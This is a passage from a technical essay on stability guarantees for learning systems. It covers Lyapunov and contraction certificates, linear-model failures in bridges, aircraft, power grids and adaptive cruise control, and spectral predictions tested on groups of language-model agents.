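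*Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity* (Fox and Shamma, 2013) connects contractive games to passivity and shows that several established learning rules are passive. Once an analyst has shown that a rule is passive, it can be paired with any contractive game. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of result to agents who respond to averaged or anticipated payoffs, and to simple approximations of delayed ones.

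Passivity also helps explain why some learners circle. *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations* (2018) shows that several versions of the basic rule are lossless, meaning they store energy but never dissipate it. Rock-paper-scissors is lossless too, so nothing in the loop dissipates a disturbance. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that in any contractive game, adding a strictly passive component, which does dissipate energy, makes an isolated equilibrium locally stable if it uses every action. Some anticipatory learning rules have this form.

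*Passivity Analysis of Higher Order Evolutionary Dynamics and Population Games* (2016) gives a partial converse for rules that are not passive. It constructs games from a generalized contractive class in which such a rule is unstable. A rule that fails the passivity test is therefore not stable in every game in the class, although it may still converge in a particular one.

These certificates are for continuous time. The drivers in Bielawski and colleagues' study also play a contractive game, but they become chaotic when they learn in large enough discrete steps.

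### One quadratic function for every linearization

If the Jacobian passes the eigenvalue test at every state, each state's Jacobian has its own quadratic Lyapunov function, but a disturbance that shrinks when measured by one function may grow when measured by the next. Using the same function at every state solves this problem.

Abdelraouf and colleagues state the result for a system dx/dt = f(x) with Jacobian A(x). Suppose there are fixed positive definite matrices P and Q such that

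PA(x) + A(x)ᵀP ≤ −Q at every state x,

where the inequality means that the difference between the two sides has no positive eigenvalues. Any two trajectories then approach each other exponentially from anywhere in the state space, a property called global incremental stability. This is contraction with a distance measure that is the same at every state: if e is the difference between two trajectories, eᵀPe keeps falling.

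Linear calculations can therefore give a global guarantee. Suppose two agents follow

dx/dt = −x + f(y), dy/dt = −y − f(x),

where the slope of f is always between 2 and 3. Every Jacobian has rows (−1, s) and (−r, −1), with r and s in that range. If P is the identity matrix, the left side of the inequality has eigenvalues −2 ± (s − r), which never exceed −1. The distance between any two trajectories shrinks by at least 39% per unit of time. The analyst only needs to check the four combinations in which r and s are 2 or 3, because the inequality then holds for everything in between.

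The condition is stronger than necessary for convergence to a fixed point. In the cubic example, the Jacobian −1 + 3ax² is negative only for |x| < 0.58/√a, so the theorem covers 58% of the basin's width, while the Lyapunov function V = x²/2 covers all of it.

Abdelraouf and colleagues apply the theorem to strictly contractive games with a symmetric payoff matrix, including the three-route network. These games are also potential games, so the theorem's main advance is the variety of learning rules it allows. It does not cover rock-paper-scissors because that game's payoff matrix is not symmetric.

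Exponential convergence also doesn't ensure that the agents reach the intended equilibrium. If the drivers in the network gradually forget old payoffs, they converge exponentially, but 26% of them end up on the third route instead of 9%.

### Stable sets

Some collectives never settle at a point but stay within a limited set of behaviours. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) construct energy functions to prove this for follow-the-regularized-leader, a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. Agents using these rules favour the actions with the highest accumulated payoffs, but a penalty limits how sharply they concentrate on them.

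Suppose each player has a shortlist of actions, and a player who switches to an action outside their shortlist always loses by it if the others stay on theirs. Then play that starts close enough to the shortlists converges to them. The energy function here measures how much the players would lose by restricting themselves to the shortlists, and it falls at a rate proportional to the probability that they play anything else. This result depends only on the players' preferences, not on the sizes of their payoffs.

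Preferences alone don't determine whether learning stays near a set of joint actions if that set can't be written as one shortlist of actions per player. Abbadi and colleagues give a game with three players and two actions each in which no player wants to leave a certain set, but learning still drifts away from it. When the first two players randomize about equally, the third gains by leaving before the others have moved to a part of the set where she would stay. In another example, four games have identical preferences and differ in a single payoff, yet the players converge to different parts of the strategy space.

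A condition on payoff sizes restores the guarantee. For each joint action inside the set and each one outside, the analyst adds up what every player would gain by switching alone to their part of the outside action. If all these sums are negative, the set is stable. For replicator dynamics, the energy function is the total probability of the joint actions outside the set. This probability falls whenever it is small but not zero.

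Under these rules, an equilibrium in which separate players randomize is never asymptotically stable, because nothing corrects a player's own deviations. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof uses the same reasoning. The drivers in the road network are different because they form a single population, and each route's travel time depends on how that population divides among the routes.

### What a Lyapunov function cannot prove

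If a collective has two stable states or a chaotic set, no Lyapunov function can prove that it converges to one point from every starting state. The analyst must then settle for a guarantee about part of the state space or for a guarantee of convergence to a set. The same problem can arise in a game with a single strict equilibrium, where any player who deviated alone would lose. Bichler and colleagues construct such a game in which some starting states never lead to the equilibrium.

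Small modelling choices can also invalidate a certificate. In one of their examples, two firms choose outputs between 0 and 1, and the price is one minus half their total output. Gradient play leads both firms to an output of 2/3 from any starting point. If the firms can only choose multiples of 1/7 and learn how often to use each one, the game has three equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In each of them, at least one firm could switch to another output without losing profit, so the proof for the continuous game no longer applies. The same problem arises for software agents that choose from a list of prices.

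Even when a suitable Lyapunov function exists, finding it can be hard. In *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013) prove that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard for systems with cubic rules. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always answer correctly in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They turn a logic puzzle into a degree-four polynomial V that is positive everywhere except at zero if and only if the puzzle has no solution. If the state moves downhill on V, zero is asymptotically stable exactly when V is positive everywhere else. A fast way to decide stability would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

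By comparison, the linear test runs in polynomial time for polynomial rules of any degree, and it determines whether small deviations die out exponentially. In the hard examples, the Jacobian at the fixed point is zero, a borderline case. Ahmadi and Parrilo use the same examples to prove that deciding whether the basin contains a given ball is NP-hard. Their proof does not show how hard that question is when the linear test succeeds.

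### Certificates found by computer

Computers can search for Lyapunov functions. The most established method restricts V to polynomials and requires both V and −dV/dt to be sums of squares of polynomials. A sum of squares can't be negative, and finding one is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. To certify only a region, the program can use the inequality that defines it. In the cubic example with V = x², −dV/dt equals 2x²(1 − ax²). Since 2x² is a multiple of a square and 1 − ax² is positive inside the basin, anyone can verify the certificate by multiplying it out.

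The search can fail even if the system is stable, because some positive polynomials are not sums of squares and because the degree of V may be too low. *On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2011) proves that the required degree can be arbitrarily high even with two variables. The computation grows quickly with the degree. For 100 agents with cubic rules, a degree-four V requires a matrix with more than 170,000 rows.

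For some stable systems, no polynomial works at all. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo found the example

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y,

which returns to zero from every starting state. If it starts at x = 1 and y = 10, however, x first grows to about 810. This peak increases exponentially with the starting value of y, and no polynomial V can allow for such growth and still fall all the way. The function ln(1 + x²) + y² can, because the logarithm compresses large values of x.

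Neural networks can represent a wider range of functions. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a network to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states, then used a separate program to search the whole region for a violation. If the program found one, they added it to the training data and repeated the process. The proof comes from the search, because sampled states can miss a violation. If V rises in one ten-thousandth of the region, testing 1,000 random states will miss it about 90% of the time.

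Their search leaves out a small ball around the fixed point, where V and its rate of change are both too close to zero for reliable numerical comparison. Linearization can cover that ball if the analyst has a bound on the nonlinear terms. But exhaustive searches become much slower as the number of variables grows, and any certificate applies only to the equations the program received.

### Guarantees about average play

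No-regret learning avoids the search for a Lyapunov function but gives a weaker guarantee. Abbadi and colleagues cite a theorem that under replicator dynamics, a player's total regret in rock-paper-scissors never exceeds ln 3, about 1.1. So after 1,000 units of time, no fixed action would have earned a player more than 0.0011 extra per unit of time on average. Yet the players may still be circling the equilibrium, as far from it as when they started.

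*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its guarantee about the mixture of past models to any number of learners whose predictions change their own data. The guarantee requires bounded losses and low regret for each learner but places no limit on the couplings between them, so it applies even when the reflexivity matrix has a spectral radius far above one. It covers the joint record of play rather than the latest models. Averaged over all rounds, no learner would have done noticeably better with a single fixed model.

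The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. With convex losses, the possible gain from switching to a fixed model is at most 1.5GD/√T after T deployments, where G bounds the slope of the loss and D is the largest distance between two models. If G and D both equal one, this bound falls to 0.01 after 22,500 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their new algorithm for a single learner needs roughly d ln(1/ε) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and ε the target accuracy. For ten parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 50 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

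Farina and Perdomo also show when one learner can replace the mixture with a single model. Perdomo and colleagues require a ratio ρ to be below one for retraining to converge. If ρ is at most one, the average of the models in Farina and Perdomo's mixture is itself approximately stable, even when ρ equals one and retraining may fail. For example, if each retraining reverses the sign of θ, retraining from θ = 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever, while their algorithm finds a model close to the fixed point at zero. When ρ is clearly above one, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

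## Where have guarantees based on linear models failed in practice?

For decades, engineers have relied on linear stability calculations for bridges, aircraft, power grids and cars. After a serious failure, investigators can often work out which assumption was wrong. The failure of a footbridge is the closest parallel to the failure of a learning collective, because the people crossing the bridge changed how they walked when it moved.

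### London's Millennium Bridge

The Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000, with up to 2,000 people on it at once. When it was crowded, the deck swayed so far sideways that many people held the handrails. According to Taylor (2002), whose company supplied the dampers that later cured the problem, the operators limited the crowd the next day. The swaying still returned occasionally, and they closed the bridge on 12 June.

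Until then, bridge designers had treated walkers as an outside load. A walker's sideways push is only about a tenth of the vertical force and alternates between left and right, and designers assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would mostly cancel. Without an outside load, a bridge's own damping makes any sideways movement die out. But these walkers reacted to the deck's movement, so a stability calculation had to include both the walkers and the deck.

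Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers at Arup, the firm that engineered the bridge, describes how the firm measured this reaction. In crowd tests on the deck, the average sideways force from each walker was F = KV, where V is the deck's sideways speed and K is a constant. An ordinary damper also exerts a force proportional to speed, but against the movement. The walkers pushed with it, so they acted as negative dampers. With N walkers, the total damping is

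c = c₀ − NK,

where c₀ is the damping of the empty bridge. Vibrations die out if c is positive and grow if it is negative.

Later tests on the bridge found a critical number as low as about 160 walkers. By the formula, vibrations would take twice as long to die out with 80 walkers as on the empty bridge, and 16 times as long with 150. With 170, the vibrations would grow until people could no longer walk normally. A bridge can therefore seem steady for years and then start swaying under a slightly larger crowd, although measuring how slowly its vibrations die out would give some warning.

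### Did the walkers have to fall into step?

The Arup engineers thought that a chance correlation between people's steps first moved the deck, and that people then found it more comfortable to walk in time with it. Strogatz and colleagues modelled this idea mathematically in 2005, treating each walker as an oscillator that gradually shifts its timing towards the bridge's. In the model, the steps stay disorganised until the number of walkers passes a critical value, after which the swaying and the synchrony develop together.

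Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that the swaying starts before walkers fall into step. If two walkers push sideways with equal and opposite forces, their pushes cancel. When the deck moves left, one walker's supporting leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The forces no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the deck further left, even though neither walker has changed the timing of a step.

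To test this, Belykh and colleagues simulated three kinds of walker and added them to the bridge one at a time. In the first model, walkers can't adjust their timing, yet the swaying begins at about the number that the damping formula predicts. In the third, walkers synchronise easily, but only after the swaying has started. An earlier study of that model had seemed to support synchronisation as the cause of the swaying, but it ran each crowd size separately and for a long time, which makes it hard to see which came first.

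Observations also fit this account. Belykh and colleagues list almost 30 bridges that have swayed under crowds, with little evidence that people walked in step. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol vibrated sideways at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking frequency.

The details of the explanation are less certain. In the simplest model, walkers who balance relative to the moving deck take energy out of it, while those who balance relative to their fixed surroundings add energy. Limited laboratory evidence suggests that people balance relative to their surroundings. Negative damping is well supported, because Arup measured it on the bridge. It is harder to settle whether synchronisation ever starts the swaying, and Belykh and colleagues claim only that it is typically a consequence.

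Negative damping can make a bridge unstable even if walkers don't fall into step with its sway. A bridge that sways at 0.4 cycles per second can therefore be at risk, even though people would have to slow their steps by a factor of 2.5 to match it. Arup's tests found no lower limit on the frequencies at risk.

### How a linear calculation fixed the bridge

Arup considered stiffening the bridge to raise its frequencies above 1.3 cycles per second, beyond the range it thought walkers could excite. Raising the lowest frequency, 0.49 cycles per second, that far would have required more than ten times the stiffness, so the firm added damping instead. It planned for a crowd of two people per square metre, compared with a peak of 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day.

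The amount of damping follows from F = KV. Arup's tests put K at about 300 newtons per metre per second. The deck is four metres wide and weighs two tonnes per metre, so each metre would carry eight people. To cancel their effect at 0.49 cycles per second, the bridge needs a damping ratio of

8 × 300 / (2 × 2,000 × 2π × 0.49) ≈ 0.19,

where a ratio of 1 would bring a displaced deck back without any oscillation. Ingenia gives the requirement as just over 20%. Engineers fitted 91 dampers, including 37 viscous ones mainly against sideways movement, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

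The repair did not depend on who was right about synchronisation, because enough damping prevents the swaying in either case. The repair was also based on a linear calculation. The original analysis had failed because it left out the coupling between the walkers and the deck, and the new calculation included a measured value for that coupling.

### Adaptive flight control

Some aircraft controllers adjust themselves during flight. A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. A high gain makes the aircraft respond precisely, but above a critical value the aircraft starts to oscillate.

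One of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes had such a controller, the MH-96. It kept raising its gains until it detected oscillations at the frequency where engineers expected instability, then lowered them. Nobody had proved that this procedure was stable. It relied on the linear idea that a loop close to its critical gain oscillates at a known frequency. Pilots generally rated the plane at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

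On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the plane's controls during a climb. The plane drifted off its heading and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into a dive, but the controller then began a sustained oscillation that prevented him from pulling out. The plane broke up and Adams died.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, assuming that the disturbance made one control surface 80% less effective. The simulated plane drifted, spun and oscillated much like the real one, although Adams recovered from the spin and the simulated plane never did. With a modern adaptive controller, it completed the flight despite the same fault. They conclude that modern methods would have made all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights safe, but a simulation of one assumed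 fault is limited evidence for that.

In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also blame failures of the electrical system and instruments, and flaws in the cockpit interface that affected the pilot's decisions. The crash is therefore weak evidence about adaptive control by itself.

A clearer failure came after researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. In 1985, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed that these proofs could fail if the real system contained even a small, fast component that the model left out. In their example, the model is dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u the control. With feedback u = −ky, the eigenvalue is −1 − 2k, so the model is stable for every positive gain k. The real system also has a component whose own disturbances die out 15 times as fast as the model's. With that component included, the eigenvalues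 s satisfy

(s + 1)(s² + 30s + 229) + 458k = 0,

and the system becomes unstable when k exceeds about 17.

An analyst who fixed the gain k at 5 could safely ignore the fast component, but a learning controller may change it. Suppose k rises at a rate of y² and a constant disturbance adds 0.5 to the control. The output y then stays close to 1/(1 + 2k), which never reaches zero, so k keeps rising. It passes 17 after about 7,100 units of time. By then the error has fallen from 1 to 0.03, so the controller performs best just before it fails. Once oscillations begin, y² grows and k rises even faster.

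The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the model had the right structure and that no disturbance persisted. Later designs stop adapting when the error is small, let the gain decay, or cap it. A cap of 10 would keep this example stable, but choosing a cap requires some knowledge of what the model leaves out.

### The Saab Gripen

The Gripen is a Swedish fighter that is unstable in pitch by design, so a computer must constantly move its control surfaces. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989, and a production aircraft crashed during a display over Stockholm in August 1993.

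Engineers had designed the control system largely with linear models, in which a control surface follows its commands however fast they change. Real actuators have a maximum speed, R. If a command swings back and forth with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, its highest speed is Aω. Below R, the linear model holds. Well above R, the surface moves at full speed all the time and lags behind the command by an angle of

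arccos(πR / (2Aω)).

When a command demands twice the actuator's maximum speed, the lag is 38° of a cycle, and at four times it is 67°. Designers often require a phase margin of 45°, meaning the loop can tolerate up to 45° of extra lag before it becomes unstable. A command at 2.2 times the maximum speed uses up all that margin. A pilot who feels the aircraft respond late may also move the stick further and faster, which increases the lag again.

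In both accidents, the assumption that disturbances would be small failed. The aircraft was stable for gentle stick movements but could become unstable after large, rapid ones. Swedish investigators of the 1993 crash found that the manufacturer and the procurement agency knew about this danger but hadn't warned pilots because they considered it too unlikely. Saab later changed the software so that a control surface moving at its speed limit reverses almost as soon as the command does, which removes much of the lag.

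### The western North American blackout of 1996

On 10 August 1996, the power grid of western North America broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost electricity. Before the break-up, generators in the north and south swung against each other in growing oscillations. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the same sequence of events with the region's standard planning model, and the oscillations in the simulation died out quickly.

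Engineers describe such oscillations by a damping ratio, ζ, which can be estimated from recordings. Each cycle multiplies the size of the swing by about e^(−2πζ), so a negative ratio means growth. The *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, or PNNL, gives these values for the day:

| Time | Event | Damping ratio | Change in swing per cycle |
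|---|---|---|---|
| 10:52 | Routine test | 8.4% | −41% |
| 14:52 | A line fails | 3.7% | −21% |
| 15:42 | Another line fails | 3.5% | −20% |
| 15:47 | Oscillations begin | −3.1% | +22% |
| 15:48 | Just before the break-up | −6.3% | +49% |

Engineers regarded anything below 4% as dangerous, so the recordings contained one warning almost an hour before the blackout and another six minutes before it. The tools to detect them were not yet installed in the control room.

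Planners had relied on simulations rather than an eigenvalue test, but both depend on accurately measured couplings. Kosterev and colleagues found that the model oversimplified a major direct-current line to California, wrongly assumed that large steam plants would respond quickly to a falling frequency, and left out some automatic controls. After they corrected these errors, the simulated oscillations still died out too readily. The results matched the recordings only when the model also represented the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps, which were running on a hot Saturday. The corrected model gave a final damping ratio of −6.35%, compared with the −7.62% they estimated from the recordings.

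After matching the recordings, Kosterev and colleagues concluded that the direct-current line had contributed to the instability by switching between control modes, which is a nonlinear effect. Engineers at Powertech Labs matched the recordings similarly well with different corrections, but concluded that the oscillations were linear and that the line had mattered little. PNNL considered the question open, partly because delays in the measuring equipment could have produced some of the evidence for the nonlinear explanation. Two models that reproduce the same failure can therefore lead engineers to different repairs.

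According to PNNL, a technical group had reported before the blackout that oscillations between Canada and California sometimes had much less damping than the models showed. The same models made a faster oscillation between northern California and Arizona look more dangerous than it was, so most engineers were watching that one instead. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes how, after the blackout, the regional council required power plants to test their equipment and update their models every five years.

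### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 also followed oscillations, but it was a different kind of failure. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, finds that operators damped the oscillations. They did so partly by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, and these measures raised the voltage.

Generators then began to disconnect to avoid damage from high voltage. Many had been absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down, so their disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), the grid lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds. Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main network but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same level.

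A Jacobian at the normal operating point would not capture these disconnections. A generator set to disconnect at 435 kilovolts stays connected at 434, so its measured response to a small change in voltage does not show that it will disconnect at a slightly higher voltage. Good damping of one oscillation therefore did not rule out this cascade.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by two Spanish utilities, is more critical of the operators. It estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and argues that the operators treated symptoms instead of the cause. But the oscillations had subsided before the voltage began its final rise, so even on this account the event was not a repeat of 1996. Neither investigation attributes the event to a mistaken linear guarantee.

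### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen distance from the one in front. A car can follow its leader stably and still brake slightly harder than the leader did. If every car in a line does this, a small slowdown at the front becomes a large one at the back. A line is string stable if disturbances don't grow from one car to the next.

Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from 2018 in *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?* (2021). They recorded how each car followed another, fitted a linear model to the data, and found that none was string stable. They then drove a line of identical cars with adaptive cruise control on. A speed change of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25, at which point the last car's system disengaged.

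A simple linear model shows how cars that are stable one by one can produce this. Suppose a car accelerates at the rate

k₁(gap − τ × own speed) + k₂(leader's speed − own speed),

where τ is the desired time gap. Each car is stable by itself whenever k₁, k₂ and τ are positive. For the line to be string stable, however, they must also satisfy

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2.

Consider a line of cars in which each car adjusts its acceleration based on its gap error (gain k₁ = 0.1) and its speed difference from the car ahead (gain k₂ = 0.2), with a target time gap of τ = 1.5 seconds. A single car's eigenvalues are −0.175 ± 0.26i, so it settles within a few tens of seconds. But k₁τ² + 2k₂τ is only 0.825, and it must be at least 2 to prevent speed changes from growing along the line. Speed changes that repeat about every 27 seconds grow by 18% from each car to the next, and after ten cars they are about five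 times as large.

The problem is the transient growth of a one-way chain, which the eigenvalues of the whole line would not reveal. Each car reacts only to the one ahead, so a line of any length has the same eigenvalues as a single car. The condition above is also a linear test, but it measures how much each car amplifies a disturbance at every frequency. Raising k₂ to 0.6 or lengthening the time gap to 2.9 seconds is enough to pass it, although longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry.

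### Where linear margins have served well

Linear methods work routinely in electronic amplifiers, conventional autopilots and the stabilisers that damp oscillations in power plants. Even on the Millennium Bridge's opening day, the vertical movement stayed within the limits the designers had predicted. In these applications, engineers can usually measure the couplings on the real system, keep it within the tested range, and rely on the rules governing its parts to stay the same. They also leave room for error. Aircraft designers, for example, commonly require a control loop to remain stable even if its gain doubles.

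The cases above can't show how often such guarantees fail, because failures are much better documented than successes. The Iberian blackout led to a 472-page report by a panel of 49 experts, while nobody investigates the many days on which a grid's oscillations die out as planned.

Less serious failures can also go unnoticed. A German footbridge swayed under a crowd in 1972, and someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge doing the same in 1975. But few engineers heard about these cases, and none of the published descriptions that Arup found gave the force that walkers exert on a moving deck. The designers of the Millennium Bridge had no measured value of K for their calculations.

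## Do spectral predictions hold for language-model agents?

Linear models have sometimes predicted how fast groups of language-model agents reach agreement, but they have been less reliable at predicting what the agents agree on, and two of the measures tested ranked groups in the wrong order. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text, including messages from other agents, and decides what to write or do next. Nobody can write down the update rule of such an agent, whereas a simple formula described how walkers pushed on the Millennium Bridge. Researchers have therefore assumed simple models of the agents, calculated eigenvalues or similar quantities, and compared the predictions with what groups of agents did.

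### Speed and destination

The earlier model of agents that average their opinions with their neighbours' is known as the DeGroot model. Its largest eigenvalue is exactly one. The second-largest in absolute value, λ₂, governs how fast disagreement dies out, and disagreement halves about every

ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

rounds. That is 3.1 rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 and 6.6 for λ₂ = 0.9. The model also predicts the final opinion, which is an average of the initial ones that gives more weight to agents with a more central place in the network.

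*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions on groups of 20 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents started out for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or remote work, and exchanged messages with their neighbours for 80 rounds. The researchers prompted each agent to give a specified weight, typically 60% or 80%, to its own previous opinion and to divide the rest equally among its neighbours, so the intended matrix did not have to be estimated. A separate model scored each message on a scale from against to for.

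Disagreement fell roughly exponentially, and in 110 experiments the average halving time closely followed the formula. But when Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the DeGroot forecast was right only 32% of the time, no better than the 33% expected from random guessing. The agents seemed to bring their own preferences. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still turn against it, while groups that started against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, the agents leaned in favour.

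A weak shared bias could produce both results. Suppose that after each round of averaging, every agent also moves 5% of the way towards an opinion that the model favours. If λ₂ is 0.8 without the bias, adding the bias makes disagreement shrink to 76% of its previous size each round. The halving time therefore falls from 3.1 rounds to 2.5, a difference that noisy data could easily hide. But the group's average opinion also moves 5% closer to the favoured opinion each round, so after 80 rounds less than 2% of the initial distance is left. The DeGroot model preserves the initial average only because its largest eigenvalue is exactly one, and the bias lowers that eigenvalue to 0.95.

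The experiments also relied on prompts that stated the weights. When the researchers removed the self-weights from the prompts, the average final disagreement doubled, from 0.083 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### One neighbour or a group

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured couplings instead of prescribing them. Yang showed an agent one neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that opinion, and recorded how far the agent's own answer moved. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the strongest coupling, 0.43, so a ten-point change in its neighbour's opinion moved its answer by 4.3 points. Qwen3.7 Max had a coupling of 0.28, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.25, GPT-5.5 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.15. The confidence intervals were less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

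In a linear model, agents with stronger couplings should end up closer together. Yang ran free-text discussions among groups of six agents, each group using a single language model, and the groups with stronger couplings ended up further apart. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed, with average final spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. The groups using the other three models, including DeepSeek, ended with spreads of 59 to 76 points.

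Yang got better results with a measurement closer to the real interaction, which gave each agent free-text arguments from a whole group and recorded how far its position moved towards theirs. This group coupling was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the others. Across 16 models, those with stronger group coupling tended to end with less disagreement (correlation with final spread −0.70, p = 0.008), and coupling accounted for about half of the variation in spread. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups also ended closer together than the other three when Yang changed the network, the group size or the starting opinions.

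The DeGroot model and its relatives are additive, meaning that each neighbour contributes separately to a sum. If one neighbour with an opinion of 80 pulls an agent upwards, five neighbours at 80 must pull at least as hard, because none of their contributions is negative. If the agent averages its neighbours, five pull exactly as hard as one. The group coupling therefore cannot be lower than the coupling to one neighbour in either case. Yet DeepSeek's coupling fell from 0.43 with one neighbour to about 0.01 with a group. Replacing numbers with text could explain part of the drop, but DeepSeek's coupling to a single neighbour who wrote an argument was still 0.27.

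Yang suggests that agents may respond to whether the others agree among themselves. Such a rule can still have a Jacobian, but an analyst has to measure its entries with the whole group present. Additive models did better when neighbours stated only numbers. In that case, five neighbours influenced Claude and GPT-5.5 roughly three times as strongly as one did.

The evidence across models is weak. Over 15 models, the rank correlation between one-neighbour and group couplings was −0.48 (p = 0.07), which Yang calls only suggestive. Additive models can also produce a negative correlation, contrary to Yang's claim, unless a group multiplies the coupling by a similar factor in every model. Suppose one model averages its neighbours, so its coupling is 0.4 with either one neighbour or five, and another sums them, so its coupling rises from 0.1 with one neighbour to 0.5 with five. Both are additive,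 but the model with the weaker one-neighbour coupling has the stronger group coupling. DeepSeek's near-zero group coupling is therefore better evidence against additivity than the correlation is, although it concerns a single model.

### New errors in every round

A spectral radius describes what happens to a disturbance after it enters the system, but language-model agents also make new mistakes as they go. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) compared three ways of organising Qwen2.5-7B agents for a 12-step calculation. In a chain, each agent did one step and handed its result to the next. In a star, four agents proposed an answer at each step and a judge combined them. In a mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted.

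Like the earlier chain of command, the chain has a communication matrix with a spectral radius of zero. Parks and Alharthi used a related matrix that adds up influence over all later steps and discounts it by 10% per step. Its spectral radius is 1 for the chain and 10 for the mesh and the star, which suggests the chain should accumulate the least error. Over 100 trials, the chain accumulated the most, averaging 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

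Their explanation is that a chain passes on every agent's mistakes in full, while the other designs average some out. Averaging four independent errors halves their typical size, so the chain should accumulate about twice as much error as the star, and the measured ratio was 1.8.

Ranking the three designs by a different quantity, the condition number, gave the correct order of sensitivity to a deliberate change in the input. The condition number is the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix can stretch a deviation. But a random ranking would be correct one time in six, and the difference between the chain and the mesh was smaller than the sampling error. Parks and Alharthi describe the work as a case study.

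Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models false claims more like an infection. Six agents running different models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. A defence that checked claims and reduced trust in unreliable agents lowered the effective reproduction number of false claims from 1.08 to 0.81, below the stability threshold of one. Crossing that threshold matters less over five rounds than over fifty, because at 1.08 per round, the four updates between rounds would increase the number of false claims by only about a third. Jamshidi's separate measure of amplification stayed slightly above one even with the defence.

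### Corrections that arrive late

Fact-checking takes time, so a verifier may correct an error that has already changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applies the idea behind the earlier model of a slow institution to this problem. In each round, agents average their beliefs with their neighbours', and a verifier subtracts a fraction β of the error each agent had δ rounds ago. The hardest error to correct is one that the whole group shares, because discussion barely reduces it. In the limiting case where discussion does not reduce it at all, the error x follows

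x(t+1) = x(t) − βx(t − δ).

To find the largest stable β, try a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ, where z is a complex number. This requires

z^δ (z − 1) = −β.

The solutions z are the eigenvalues. As β rises from zero, stability ends when one of them first reaches an absolute value of one, so that z = e^(iθ), where θ is the angle by which the oscillation advances each round. The two sides of the equation must then have the same angle. On the left, z^δ contributes δθ and z − 1 contributes (π + θ)/2. The right side is a negative number, whose angle is π. The smallest solution is θ = π/(2δ + 1). The two sides must also have the same size, and the size of z − 1 is 2 sin(θ/2), so the limit is

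β = 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | Largest stable correction | Period of the oscillation at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

A verifier that removes half of the error it sees is therefore safe with a delay of two rounds, but causes growing oscillations with a delay of five. At the stability limit, the delay is about a quarter of the oscillation's period, as it was for the slow institution.

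If discussion reduces the error, the verifier can be somewhat stronger. For an error that would shrink by 20% per round without a verifier, the limit on the verifier's strength at a delay of two rounds rises from 0.618 to 0.677. These limits assume that the two agents in each pair influence each other equally and that only the corrections are late. If messages between agents are equally late, the strength of the discussion counts towards the same limit, and discussion alone can destabilise the group. The calculation does not determine which type of Hopf bifurcation would occur in a nonlinear system.

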